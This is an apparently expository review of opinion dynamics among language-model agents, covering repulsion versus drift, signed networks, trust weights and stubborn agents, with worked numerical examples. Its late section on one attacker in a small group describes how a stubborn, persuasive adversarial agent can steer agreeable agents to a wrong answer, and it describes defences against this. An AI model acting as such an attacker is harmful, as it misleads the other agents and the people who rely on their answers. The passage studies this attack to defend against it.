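Averaging closes the gaps between opinions, while anchors and confidence thresholds at most preserve them. Polarization, in which two groups move toward opposite ends of the scale, therefore needs another mechanism. One candidate is repulsion, where an agent moves away from a peer it disagrees with. Small open models often appear to do this in experiments, but a test on five larger models found no such movement. Much of the apparent repulsion may come from the models' own drift.

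### How a gap can widen

An agent's realized weight is how far it moves toward a peer's opinion, divided by the distance between their opinions. Under averaging, this weight is always between 0 and 1. A negative weight means the agent moves away from the peer, which can widen the gap between them.

Suppose two agents hold opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, and each has a realized weight of −0.2. The first agent moves by −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04, to 0.36, and the second moves to 0.64. If both agents have weight w, each round multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2w, which is 1.4 here.

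| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.116 | 0 |
| Second agent | 0.600 | 0.640 | 0.696 | 0.774 | 0.884 | 1 |
| Gap | 0.200 | 0.280 | 0.392 | 0.549 | 0.768 | 1 |

In round five the formula gives a gap of 1.08, which is wider than the scale, so the agents stop at its ends.

An agent with a weight above 1 overshoots, moving past its peer's opinion. If both agents had a weight of 1.2, each round they would swap sides and the gap would again grow by a factor of 1.4.

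Opinions can move outside their previous range without polarizing. If the agent at 0.4 jumps to 0.65 while the agent at 0.6 rises to 0.7, both end up outside the old range, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. Dhayalkar proves in *Network Topology Does Not Matter* that if no agent leaves the range of the opinions it sees by more than δ, the range of the whole group widens by at most 2δ in a round. It can widen by the full 2δ only if one agent moves above the old range and another moves below it.

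Opinions can also move apart without any negative weights if the agents have different bias terms. Suppose the agents at 0.4 and 0.6 ignore each other, and each gives a weight of 0.2 to its bias term, which is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. After one round they are at 0.32 and 0.68. An observer who saw only these opinions would calculate a realized weight of −0.4 for each agent, although neither responded to the other.

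### Links that repel

A signed network marks each link as positive or negative. Agents move toward the opinions of peers they have positive links with, as in averaging. For negative links, Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, review two rules. If x is the agent's opinion, y the peer's, r the strength of the link and 0 the neutral point of the scale, the rules are:

- Repelling rule: next opinion = x + r (x − y)
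- Opposing rule: next opinion = x + r (−y − x)

Under the repelling rule, the agent moves away from the peer, as in the example above. Under the opposing rule, it moves toward the mirror image of the peer's opinion, so on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent moves toward 0.1 if the peer is at 0.9.

With the opposing rule, a connected group splits into two opposed camps if the network is structurally balanced. This means the agents can form two groups with only positive links inside each group and only negative links between them. Equivalently, no closed loop has an odd number of negative links. If every agent is linked to every other, it is enough to check that each set of three agents has either one or three positive links.

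In the running example, where the agents start at 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, suppose the link between agents 1 and 2 is negative and the link between agents 2 and 3 is positive. This network has no loops, so it is balanced, with agent 1 in one camp and agents 2 and 3 in the other. If the links are two-way and not too strong, then by the theorem agent 1 ends at 0.77 and agents 2 and 3 end at 0.23. The camps end equally far from the neutral point, 0.5, and both are less extreme than agent 1 was at the start. If the network were unbalanced, all three agents would end at 0.5.

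With the repelling rule, the outcome depends on whether the positive links alone connect the whole group. If they do not, as in this example, where agent 1 has no positive link, even very weak repulsion drives opinions apart for almost any starting point. If they do, Shi and colleagues show that the group still reaches consensus at its starting mean as long as the repulsion is below a critical strength.

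Suppose that agent 3 now has positive links of strength 0.2 with agents 1 and 2, which repel each other with strength r. Each round multiplies the gap between agents 1 and 2 by 1 − 0.2 + 2r, so the critical repulsion strength is 0.1. At r = 0.05 the gap shrinks by 10% a round, and at r = 0.15 it grows by 10%. So a mutual contact can bring two agents that repel each other into agreement if the repulsion is weak enough.

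Shi and colleagues also study a version in which opinions stop at the ends of the scale and one randomly chosen pair interacts at a time. The two camps end at opposite extremes if every agent is linked to every other, the network is balanced, and repulsion is strong enough. If the positive links instead connect the whole group robustly and both attraction and repulsion are strong, each agent keeps swinging between the extremes indefinitely.

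These theorems take the signs of the links as given. So does *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks* (2026), which studies when groups reach consensus, split into two camps or form several clusters. For language-model agents, researchers first have to establish whether any links are negative.

### A grid of single exchanges

Dhayalkar tested this with short artificial conversations. Each prompt contains a claim and an answer, presented as the model's own, that gives a percentage confidence in the claim. The model then receives a message with a peer's estimate and a request to update its answer. The model's initial position and the peer's each take one of seven values, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.15.

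Of the 45 claims, 15 were true (octopuses have three hearts), 15 were popular myths (goldfish have a three-second memory) and 15 were uncertain (humans will land on Mars before 2040). The four versions of the peer's message were neutral, confident, hesitant, and long but neutral. This gives 7 × 7 × 45 × 4 = 8,820 exchanges per model. Another 315 measurements per model, taken without a peer's message, served as the control. The total for eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters is 73,080 measurements. Dhayalkar calculated each new opinion from token probabilities.

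The table shows how often updates broke the rules of averaging. "Against drift" counts only escapes in the direction opposite to how the model moves without a peer. The last two columns show the average change in the mean of two agents' opinions after each has read the other's.

| Model | Updates outside the range of the two opinions | Outside the range and against drift | Negative realized weights | Shift in mean, true claims | Shift in mean, myths |
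|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68.3% | 38.0% | 21.9% | +0.229 | +0.248 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 46.9% | 10.2% | 18.6% | +0.100 | +0.096 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 22.3% | 8.5% | 8.1% | +0.003 | −0.070 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.1% | 12.7% | 21.5% | +0.069 | −0.025 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0% | 8.0% | 13.2% | +0.102 | −0.015 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.0% | 4.9% | 24.2% | +0.107 | −0.040 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.4% | 3.7% | 14.3% | +0.187 | −0.088 |
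| Mistral 7B | 35.2% | 8.5% | 4.7% | +0.050 | −0.084 |

Between 22% and 68% of updates left the range, and 4% to 38% did so against the model's own drift. Between 5% and 24% of realized weights were negative. Averaging would give zero for all three measures. Larger Qwen models did not consistently have fewer negative weights, since the 7B model had almost as many as the 0.5B model.

The first column probably overstates the problem, because in a seventh of the grid's exchanges the agent and its peer hold the same opinion. The range between their opinions is then a single point, so even a small move counts as leaving it. For the realized weights, Dhayalkar used only the 5,040 exchanges per model in which the opinions were at least 0.30 apart, because dividing by a small distance makes the ratio unstable.

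### Repulsion or drift

Dhayalkar corrected the range escapes for drift but not the negative weights. A bias term can produce both without any repulsion. Suppose an agent at 0.5 reads a peer at 0.2 and gives a weight of 0.5 to its own opinion, 0.2 to the peer's and 0.3 to a bias term of 0.9. Its new opinion is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.27 = 0.56, which is outside the range of the two opinions, and the realized weight on the peer is −0.2.

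The agent was nevertheless attracted to its peer. If it had ignored the peer and put the extra 0.2 of weight on its own opinion, it would have risen to 0.62. A peer that followed the same rule would rise from 0.2 to 0.47, so the gap would shrink from 0.30 to 0.09. By contrast, in this section's first example, the same realized weight of −0.2 sent two agents to opposite ends of the scale.

Dhayalkar proves that no matrix of non-negative trust weights can reproduce a negative realized weight. That rules out pure averaging for these updates, but not averaging combined with a bias term.

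The published counts partly indicate how many negative weights are due to drift. An agent with a negative weight moves away from its peer, so its new opinion always falls outside the range between its old opinion and the peer's. For Gemma 2, about 1,220 weights were negative, but only about 430 updates left the range against the drift. At least 65% of the negative weights therefore came from moves in the direction of the drift. For Llama, the minimum is about 55%. These minimums would be lower if the counts of updates leaving the range excluded very small moves that the weight counts included.

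For the other models, the same calculation gives a minimum of 4% or less, so most of their negative weights could still reflect real repulsion. A fixed bias term cannot explain escapes against the drift, because it pulls the agent the same way with or without a peer. These escapes made up 38% of updates for the smallest Qwen model. They could come from repulsion, from overshoot, or from a peer message that changes the model's bias instead of adding to it.

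The direction of the drift also differs between models. The two smallest Qwen models became more confident in both true claims and myths by similar amounts, which suggests they tend to agree with whatever claim they see. Llama became more confident in true claims and less confident in myths. A bias term near 1 for true claims and near 0 for myths would produce this pattern. Of Llama's range escapes, 91% went in the direction of its drift.

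### Twelve agents over eight rounds

Dhayalkar then tested whether the measured updates also describe how groups behave. Each group of twelve agents discussed one of four claims for eight rounds on a complete network, a ring, a star or a small-world network (mostly local links with a few long-range ones). In each round, every agent read one neighbour's estimate in the neutral wording. Five random starts for each combination of claim and network gave 80 groups per model and 640 in all.

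To predict these groups, Dhayalkar turned the 7 × 7 grid for each claim into a continuous update rule by interpolating between the measured points. Dhayalkar compared this rule with DeGroot averaging in which each agent gave its neighbour a weight of 0.5. Both rules used the same starting opinions and sequence of encounters as the real agents.

When both rules received the real opinions after each round and predicted only the next round's, DeGroot's error was 1.28 to 4.05 times the measured rule's, depending on the model. This is good evidence that measurements from single exchanges carry over to groups. It is weaker evidence against averaging, because Dhayalkar did not fit DeGroot's weight to the data, so part of DeGroot's larger error may come from the choice of weight. For example, if an agent at 0.3 reads an opinion of 0.7 and moves to 0.38, a weight of 0.5 predicts 0.50, but a weight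 of 0.2 predicts the move exactly.

A better weight would not correct the predicted end point, however, because DeGroot averaging roughly preserves the group's mean whatever the weight is, as long as all agents use the same weight and have similar numbers of neighbours. For a myth discussed by agents running on Qwen2.5 3B, averaging predicted that the agents' confidence would rise toward the group's starting mean, but it fell. A bias term could shift the mean, but Dhayalkar did not test averaging with a fitted one.

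The groups' final confidence depended strongly on the model. On myths, Llama groups finished with an average confidence of 0.14, Gemma 2 groups with 0.35 and Mistral groups with 0.47. Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 groups finished at 0.73 and 0.79, so they mostly believed the myths.

The distance between the highest and lowest opinions grew in 5.9% to 25.6% of rounds, depending on the model. DeGroot averaging never produced such an increase, and a linear rule with a single shared bias term cannot produce one, so the real agents must have departed from both rules in these rounds. But the count does not measure how large the increases were, and in a group that nearly agrees, a change of one percentage point can widen the range. Dhayalkar also rounded the opinions that agents read to whole percentages, which could cause some very small increases.

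### What wording changes

In the grid experiment, the wording of a peer's message changed the realized weight for most models even when the number in the message was the same. To see how this would affect a group, Dhayalkar applied the measured updates in large simulated populations. Confident messages led to a lower final average confidence than neutral ones for seven of the eight models. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average was 0.76 with neutral messages and 0.48 with confident ones. For Qwen2.5 3B, it was 0.61 when all messages were hesitant and 0.30 when they were all confident.

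Dhayalkar also compared runs that differed only in wording. The gap between the highest and lowest final averages had a mean of 0.12 to 0.43, depending on the model, and reached 0.85 in one comparison. Small effects can build up to gaps this large over the simulation's 30 rounds.

The different end points suggest that wording changes the drift as well as the weight that all agents give to one another. A change in that weight alone would mainly affect how fast they agree. However, these results come from a simulation in which every message in a run had the same wording. The real 12-agent groups used only neutral messages, so the effect of wording on a real group's final opinion is untested.

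Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, varied the tone of written posts. They gave each agent a post and a description of its current stance, then asked for an updated stance on an 11-level scale from −1 to 1. Neutral posts moved agents toward the sender by 0.23 on average, while aggressive posts expressing the same stance moved them by only 0.06. Hostile language made the posts much less persuasive but did not, on average, push agents away from the sender.

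### Larger models and hostile neighbours

*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) tested for repulsion in five models that were at or near the frontier at the time: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max. Each agent held a strong opinion and faced a neighbour hostile to it. All five either moved toward the neighbour or did not move. Yang reports the direction of these responses but not their size.

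Yang's and Dhayalkar's results may differ because of the models, but the measurement method also matters. Yang compares the answers an agent gives to neighbours with different opinions, which removes the drift, as in the paired debates of Brockers and colleagues. In the example with a bias term of 0.9, raising the peer's opinion from 0.2 to 0.8 would raise the agent's answer from 0.56 to 0.68. This gives a weight of +0.2, whereas the realized weight in the original exchange was −0.2. Applying Yang's method to Dhayalkar's grid would show how many of the small models are truly repelled by their peers.

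The topics may also contribute to the difference, since two thirds of Dhayalkar's claims had a known answer. Yang found that groups discussing remote work or nuclear power stayed within about one point of their starting mean on a 100-point scale. On the claim that the Earth is flat, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended 46 points below their starting mean. If an agent's estimate falls this far after it reads a higher one, its realized weight is negative even if the higher estimate had no effect.

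To test for polarization, Yang placed agents in two communities, one starting with low opinions and the other with high opinions. Without special instructions, the gap between the communities shrank to 38–55% of its original size, depending on the model. When agents were prompted to show confirmation bias, the gap ended at 102–109%. The communities mostly stayed where they were and did not move to the extremes, though Yang calls this result "induced polarization".

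The instruction also asked for confirmation bias, which is different from hostility toward the other community. Active polarization appeared only in Yang's equations for simulated agents that repel one another. In simplified form, each round multiplies the gap between two equal communities by:

1 + 2 × strength of repulsion × share of links that cross between the communities

With a repulsion of 0.2, the factor is 1.4 when all links cross between communities, as in the two-agent example, and 1.1 when a quarter of them do. Yang's agents did not become hostile unprompted. However, Yang cites work by Cisneros-Velarde in which agents with explicitly friendly and hostile relations could reach structural balance, so assigned hostility may well divide a group.

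The finding that uninstructed groups converge is also limited because it comes from small groups that exchanged numbers. When groups of six debated in free text, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups nearly agreed after four rounds, but the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups still had a spread of 59 to 76 points on the 100-point scale. One of the 11 open models in a follow-up test, Llama 3.1 70B, moved slightly away from a group that argued in free text. Its measured response was −0.10, where zero would mean it ignored the group.

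Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication*, report more repulsion. They gave 95 agents running on Qwen3 8B different ages, jobs and incomes and had them discuss vaccination in pairs. In one condition, they classified 29.6% of the responses as moves away from the neighbour. However, the group's average opinion rose in all four conditions, and an agent that drifts upward while talking to a more sceptical neighbour would be counted as moving away even if the neighbour did not repel it.

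The spread of opinions also grew in these simulations, but mostly because of a programmed rule. Agents whose opinion rises above zero may get vaccinated, which permanently fixes their opinion at 1. In the baseline condition, 47% of agents were vaccinated by the end and the average opinion was 0.39, so the others must have averaged about −0.15. The gap between these two groups alone gives a standard deviation of about 0.58, close to the reported 0.60. Zhang and Jiang acknowledge that this rule contributes to the polarization.

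### Spreading apart without a discussion

A control without discussion shows whether agents' opinions move apart even when the agents don't interact. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave ten agents different personas, such as a rural mechanic sceptical of electric cars, and had them discuss subsidies for such cars for 20 rounds. After each round the agents answered a six-item questionnaire, which produced an opinion between −1 and 1. In the control, they answered the same questionnaire repeatedly but neither wrote nor read statements.

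The standard deviation of opinions was 0.47 at the start. Among GPT-4.1 agents, it rose to 0.60 in the control, without discussion, but fell to 0.34 when they talked. Their personas probably pulled them in different directions, like agents with different bias terms, and discussion worked against this pull. Claude Opus 5 agents moved together about as much without discussion (0.14) as with it (0.16). Claude Sonnet 5 agents ended further apart with discussion (0.36) than without it (about 0.27). This could reflect repulsion, although they still ended closer together than they had started.

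No group polarized when all agents started neutral and their personas favoured neither side. The researchers also tried letting each agent hear only the peer it found most compelling and, separately, making agents favour arguments for their own side. Neither change polarized any group they tested.

Group labels had a stronger effect. The researchers assigned agents to camps based on their starting opinions, described each camp's position and gave members of an agent's own camp more influence. Under these conditions, the standard deviation for GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.47 to 0.58, which the researchers describe as outright polarization. It fell or stayed the same for the other five models.

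Yet the GPT-4.1 agents spread slightly further, to 0.60, without discussion. The labels may therefore have polarized them by keeping discussion from pulling them together, not by making the camps repel each other. GPT-4.1 agents with strongly committed personas behaved similarly. During discussion, the average among supporters of the subsidies rose from 0.67 to 0.91, but the whole group spread further apart without discussion (0.85) than with it (0.75).

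## Trust weights and stubborn agents

The sign of a trust weight determines whether two agents attract or repel each other, and its size determines how strongly one agent's opinion influences the other's. To plan a debate with the matrix W of these weights, a designer would have to set or measure its entries, then rely on them to hold for another group or question. Experiments with language-model agents only partly support each step. The weights matter most when one agent never changes its opinion, because under pure averaging even a very small weight on that agent is enough to move everyone else.

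### Weights stated in the prompt

Yazici and colleagues specified in the prompts how much weight each agent should give its own opinion, 0.80 for self-confident agents and 0.60 for open-minded ones, and the final standard deviation averaged 0.083. In another 108 runs, they left out the numbers but kept the character descriptions, and the average was 0.165. The difference is about nine times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

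The stated weights also roughly controlled how fast the agents converged. For 20 agents on a complete network, DeGroot averaging gives a halving time of 1.3 rounds if all are open-minded and 2.9 rounds if all are self-confident. The halving times in the experiments followed the values calculated from the stated weights. Individual agents may have followed the instruction only loosely, since they had to turn a weight of 0.20 into a change in the wording of a short text. The published prompts give only a total weight for all other participants, so the equal split among neighbours comes from the researchers' matrix.

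A plausible reason why more disagreement remained without the numbers is that some self-confident agents hardly moved at all. Their prompt described them as "stubborn about your opinion", and without a number they could take this to mean that they should hold out. Two agents that hold out on opposite sides are enough to preserve disagreement in the whole group. When the prompt included the figure of 0.80, it instructed even a stubborn agent to give way a little in every round. Slower averaging can hardly explain the difference. For a spread of 0.4 to fall only to 0.165 over some 75 rounds, ρ would have to be about 0.99, which means that agents gave their own opinions a weight of 98% or 99%. Agents told to be open-minded are unlikely to have done that.

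### A separate weight for every link

If the weights are not stated, a researcher has to estimate them, and W can contain one for every link. Most of the fits by Probine and colleagues avoid this by assuming that an agent gives all its neighbours equal weight. To test the assumption, they ran two sets of debates, each on a single network, and fitted the rule with anchoring and bias twice, once with equal weights and once with estimated weights.

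| Agents and topic | Weights on neighbours | Squared error on fitted runs (× 1,000) | Wasserstein distance on held-out runs | Error in the mean on held-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, vaccines | Equal | 14.03 | 0.616 | 0.207 |
| Gemma 3, vaccines | Separate for each link | 13.53 | 0.613 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | Equal | 23.85 | 0.827 | 0.249 |
| Llama 3.1, climate | Separate for each link | 23.23 | 0.862 | 0.310 |

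On new runs, separate weights helped slightly for Gemma and did harm for Llama, so most of what they captured in the fitted runs was probably random variation. The set-up also gives reason to expect equal weights, because the agents were copies of one model and the program randomly chose which of their neighbours' posts they read.

But the test could have detected little, because both sets of agents gave their neighbours a total weight of less than 0.02 in the main experiments. If a Gemma agent has four neighbours, doubling the weight on one of them moves the agent's opinion by at most 0.008 on the two-unit scale, far less than the typical one-step error. Qwen agents discussing vaccines would have been a better test case, because they gave their neighbours a weight of 0.172.

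Probine and colleagues conclude that the dynamics they recovered are largely preserved across networks. Their main experiments, which used the same few parameters to predict runs on new networks, support this better than the comparison in the table. But a rule with no interaction between agents predicted those runs about as well. The bias and the weight on an agent's own opinion evidently carry over to a new network, but the experiments give little evidence about whether the weight on neighbours does.

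### Measuring the response to one peer

An experimenter can measure a trust weight directly by changing what one peer says and keeping everything else fixed. Yang shows an agent a neighbour's opinion, varies that opinion, and fits a straight line to the agent's answers. The slope of the line is the coupling gain, and the model's own drift does not affect it. If the neighbour's opinion rises by 10 points and the agent's answer rises by 2, the gain is 0.2.

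With 20 repetitions per model, the gains were 0.43 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 0.28 for Qwen3.7 Max, 0.25 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.18 for GPT-5.5 and 0.15 for Claude Opus 4.8. The confidence intervals were less than 0.025 wide, and rewording the prompt made little difference. Yazici and colleagues' prompts assigned a weight of 0.20 or 0.40 to all the other participants. These five models therefore give a peer about as much weight without being told to.

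"Trust" may be the wrong word for what the gain measures. When Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with an unattributed number, the gain went from 0.47 to 0.50 for DeepSeek and from 0.11 to 0.09 for Claude. The agents apparently treated a peer's opinion as one more piece of evidence. The form of that evidence mattered more than its source. When a written argument replaced a bare number, the gain rose from 0.18 to 0.35 for GPT-5.5 and fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for DeepSeek.

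### From one peer to a group

If the weights in W behave as the opinion-dynamics models assume, an agent's response to one peer should predict its response to several. Suppose each of five peers has the same weight, relative to everything else that shapes the agent's answer, as a single peer has alone. For Claude, a single peer has a weight of 0.15 and everything else has 0.85. Five peers who agree would then have a combined weight of 0.75 against 0.85, or 0.47 of the total. The same calculation gives 0.52 for GPT-5.5. Yang measured 0.42 for Claude and 0.67 for GPT-5.5 when the five peers stated numbers, so the prediction is roughly right for Claude and too low for GPT-5.5.

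It fails when the groups debate in free text. Yang measured how far such a group pulls an agent toward the group's position, then had six agents of each model debate.

| Model | Response to one peer's number | Response to a free-text group | Final spread in free-text debates (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | about 0.01 | 59 to 76 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
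| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59 to 76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

Claude agents reached agreement most easily and DeepSeek agents least easily, the opposite of what the first column would suggest. A model's response to a free-text group predicted the final spread much better. Across 16 models, including 11 with open weights, the correlation between the two was −0.70 (95% interval −0.87 to −0.48), which leaves about half the variation unexplained. Mixtral 8x22B, for instance, responded strongly to a group in the test but stayed divided in the debates.

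Yang argues that agents do not add up the influence of separate peers. In DeGroot averaging, Friedkin-Johnsen anchoring and bounded confidence, an agent responds to a weighted sum of what it reads. Yang proves that under any such rule, a model that responds to one peer must also respond to several peers who agree with one another. The two responses therefore can't be negatively correlated across models, but in the data they were, with a rank correlation of −0.48 over 15 models. Possibly, agents react to the agreement itself and some models discount it.

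The evidence for this is weaker than the reversed ranking suggests. A correlation of that size would arise by chance about 7% of the time, and Yang calls it suggestive. The comparison also mixes two changes, from one peer to several and from numbers to text. DeepSeek shows the clearest difference between one peer and a group when both use text. Its response was 0.27 to a single written argument and close to zero to a free-text group. For GPT-5.5, the figures were closer, at 0.35 and 0.21. Whatever the cause, a weight measured with a single peer giving a number is a poor basis for predicting a written debate.

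### Weights that change with the question

The weights may also differ from one question to the next, and *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* bases its account of debate on this possibility. If the parameters of the Friedkin-Johnsen model are the same for every question, the group's final belief is always the same weighted average of its members' first beliefs, so a program could replace the debate by averaging the first answers with those weights. If the parameters depend on the question, the group can give most influence to whichever agent is good at that question. In machine learning, a system that shifts weight among its components in this way is called a mixture of experts, and the part that chooses the weights is called the router. In a debate, the weights emerge from the exchange of messages rather than from a trained router.

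The researchers had five agents debate for five rounds on a complete network. The agents ran on GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-72B, and answered 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, 300 from BBQ (a test for social bias) and 100 from CommonsenseQA. In some runs, prompts gave them different roles, areas of expertise or writing styles. The researchers fitted the Friedkin-Johnsen model to each debate separately. The fitted probabilities were typically off by about 0.04, and the fitted parameters varied widely between questions.

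Some of that variation must be noise. With five agents, each fit can estimate up to 25 parameters from five rounds, and rounds after the agents agree add little information. With so little data, the estimates would differ between debates even if the agents behaved the same way every time. The researchers report no held-out test of these fits, but they ran every question with three random seeds, so they could check whether the parameters from one run predict another run of the same question.

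The estimates showed a pattern that pure noise would not produce. A statistical model given the agents' first beliefs, competence and prompts explained 70% of the variation in influence in test data. It also identified whether an agent was the most influential in its group with 90% accuracy, although always answering "no" would be right about 80% of the time in groups of five. The strongest predictor was confidence, meaning how far an agent concentrates its probability on few answers, especially an agent's confidence relative to that of the second most confident agent in the group. Competent agents also tended to have more influence, but that relation was weaker.

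The estimate may overstate the influence of confident agents. Suppose two agents start with a belief of 0.65 in an answer and a third with 0.95, and all three end at 0.92. A weighted average of the initial beliefs equals 0.92 only if the third agent has a weight of 0.9. The fit would therefore assign it nearly all the influence, even if the other two had become more confident by thinking again. In the diagnosis debates of Pokharel and Dantu, whole groups grew more confident than any member had been, which suggests that agents do gain confidence this way.

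The researchers also report that the most stubborn agent in a group tends to be the most influential. The formula makes this result hard to avoid because it multiplies each agent's influence by its stubbornness, the share of each update that pulls it back to its first belief. If two otherwise identical agents have stubbornness values of 0.002 and 0.001, they receive two thirds and one third of the influence. This split describes where the debate would settle after hundreds of rounds, so it has almost no bearing on a debate of five rounds.

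### When a group beats a fixed average

*Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* also proves that variable weights beat fixed ones if the gain from favouring competent agents is larger than the lost benefit of diversity. For example, one agent might give the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9, and another might give it 0.4. Their Brier losses, the sums of the squared errors in the probabilities, are 0.02 and 0.72, or 0.37 on average. An equal average of the two beliefs puts 0.65 on the right answer and has a loss of 0.245. The saving of 0.125 is the benefit of diversity. Following the better agent alone gives up this benefit but lowers the average loss from 0.37 to 0.02, a larger gain of 0.35.

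A group that follows the wrong agent has a loss of 0.72. When the better agent changes from question to question, following a single agent beats the equal average only if the group picks the better one more than about 68% of the time. Picking the more confident agent will not be that reliable if agents are often confident and wrong.

A lower Brier loss does not always mean more correct answers, since the equal average in the previous example already favours the right one. Following the most confident agent improves accuracy when that agent is right and most of the others share a mistake. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and one of five agents gives the right answer 0.9, while each of the others gives it 0.2 and gives the same wrong answer 0.5. The equal average is then 0.34 for the right answer and 0.41 for the wrong one, but a group that followed its most confident member would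 answer correctly.

To see whether real debates have this advantage, the researchers compared them with a single set of weights, chosen for accuracy and used for every question. The table counts the results for the 12 combinations of model and prompt on each test.

| Test | Debate more accurate | Equal | Fixed weights more accurate | Average advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1.3 points |
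| BBQ | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.0 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 1 | 3 | 8 | −0.6 points |

The advantage on MMLU-Pro is consistent but small, about four questions in 300. Variable weights may not be the cause. The GPT-4o agents in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* became more accurate when they reconsidered their answers on their own, and a fixed average of first answers leaves out that improvement.

### An agent that never moves

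A fully stubborn agent keeps its opinion whatever it reads. Suppose its opinion is s, and every other agent holds opinion x and gives the stubborn agent weight w in W. Under pure averaging, x becomes (1 − w) x + w s after one round, so each round closes a fraction w of the gap between x and s. The others converge to s for any positive w, and w affects only how long this takes. The gap halves in about 13.5 rounds at w = 0.05 and about 69 rounds at w = 0.01.

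An anchor or a bias term changes the end point as well as the speed. If x(0) is the others' starting opinion, they settle at:

x* = (c w s + a x(0) + β b) / (c w + a + β)

The fixed agent is now one of three pulls on the others' opinion. With c = 0.7, β = 0.3, b = 0.3, no anchoring and w = 0.1, the agent's share is 0.07 / 0.37, or 19%. If its opinion is 0.95, the others settle near 0.42. The table shows the others' opinion over time when they start at 0.3.

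| | Start | Round 5 | Round 10 | Round 20 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure averaging, w = 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Pure averaging, w = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| With bias, w = 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

An anchor of the same strength would give the same last row here, because b and the starting opinion are both 0.3. But agents' attachment to their first opinions seems too weak to protect them from a stubborn agent. Yang estimated that the first opinion had a weight of at most 0.08 for the Claude and GPT-5.5 agents in the free-text debates. With a = 0.08 and no bias, an agent fixed at 0.95 would bring the others to about 0.65.

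How much a bias term protects a group from a fixed agent depends on the model and the question. Yang had groups estimate how much of the Earth's surface is water, starting from different average estimates. Qwen groups ended near the true value of 71% wherever they started, while the final averages of DeepSeek and Gemini groups moved one for one with their starting averages. By the formula, a single fixed agent should therefore have little effect on the Qwen groups and, given enough rounds, a large effect on the other two, though Yang did not test this.

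### One attacker in a small group

Abedini and colleagues studied a fixed agent as a security problem. They found that a single attacker can get a small group to adopt a wrong answer if the attacker is stubborn and persuasive enough. Agents that the researchers had made agreeable were especially vulnerable. Once some of them have changed their minds, their messages also support the attacker's answer.

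From the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the researchers identify three protections that each lower the attacker's share in the formula for x*. The first is to add honest agents, which reduces w if attention is spread evenly, but each extra agent takes more computing time. The second is to make agents hold more firmly to their first beliefs, which raises a but reduces agreement among the honest agents. The third is to trust the suspect agent less, and the researchers use this in a defence that adjusts the weights during the debate. They report that it limits an attacker's influence while preserving cooperation, even when the attacker adapts to it.

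If agents only average opinions, lower trust in the attacker slows their movement toward its opinion but does not stop it. The delay can be enough in a short debate. At w = 0.01, the other agents cover less than 10% of the distance to the attacker's opinion in ten rounds.

### A committed tenth in a large population

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* reports what looks like the opposite result. Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents using update rules measured from eight small models. Up to 10% of the agents were committed, meaning the program reset their confidence in the claim to 0.95 after every round. In each of 30 rounds, every agent read one randomly chosen neighbour. Committing 10% of the agents changed the final average by at most 0.15.

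Pure averaging predicts a much larger effect. If agents give the neighbour they read a weight of 0.5, and one neighbour in ten is committed, the committed agents have an average weight of 0.05. Over 30 rounds, the other agents would move from 0.3 to 0.81, which is 79% of the way to the committed agents' opinion of 0.95. With the bias term from the example above, they would reach only 0.37. The average of the whole population would then be 0.43, or 0.13 higher than without the committed agents, and about half of this increase would come from counting the committed agents' own opinions. A bias of ordinary strength is therefore enough to explain a shift as large as Dhayalkar found.

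The two studies are therefore compatible. Abedini and colleagues' attacker made up between an eighth and a quarter of its group and supported its answer with arguments, and the prompts told some of the other agents to yield to any reasoning. Dhayalkar's committed agents only repeated a number, and the agents they were trying to sway had a strong drift of their own. If the bias weight fell to 0.05 and the weight on the fixed agent rose to 0.15, the formula would place the other agents at 0.78 instead of 0.42.

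Dhayalkar also found that committed agents prevent agreement. The table shows the share of simulated runs that reached consensus for the six models with reported figures.

| Model | No committed agents | 10% committed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90.7% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.7% | 25.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.4% | 9.9% |

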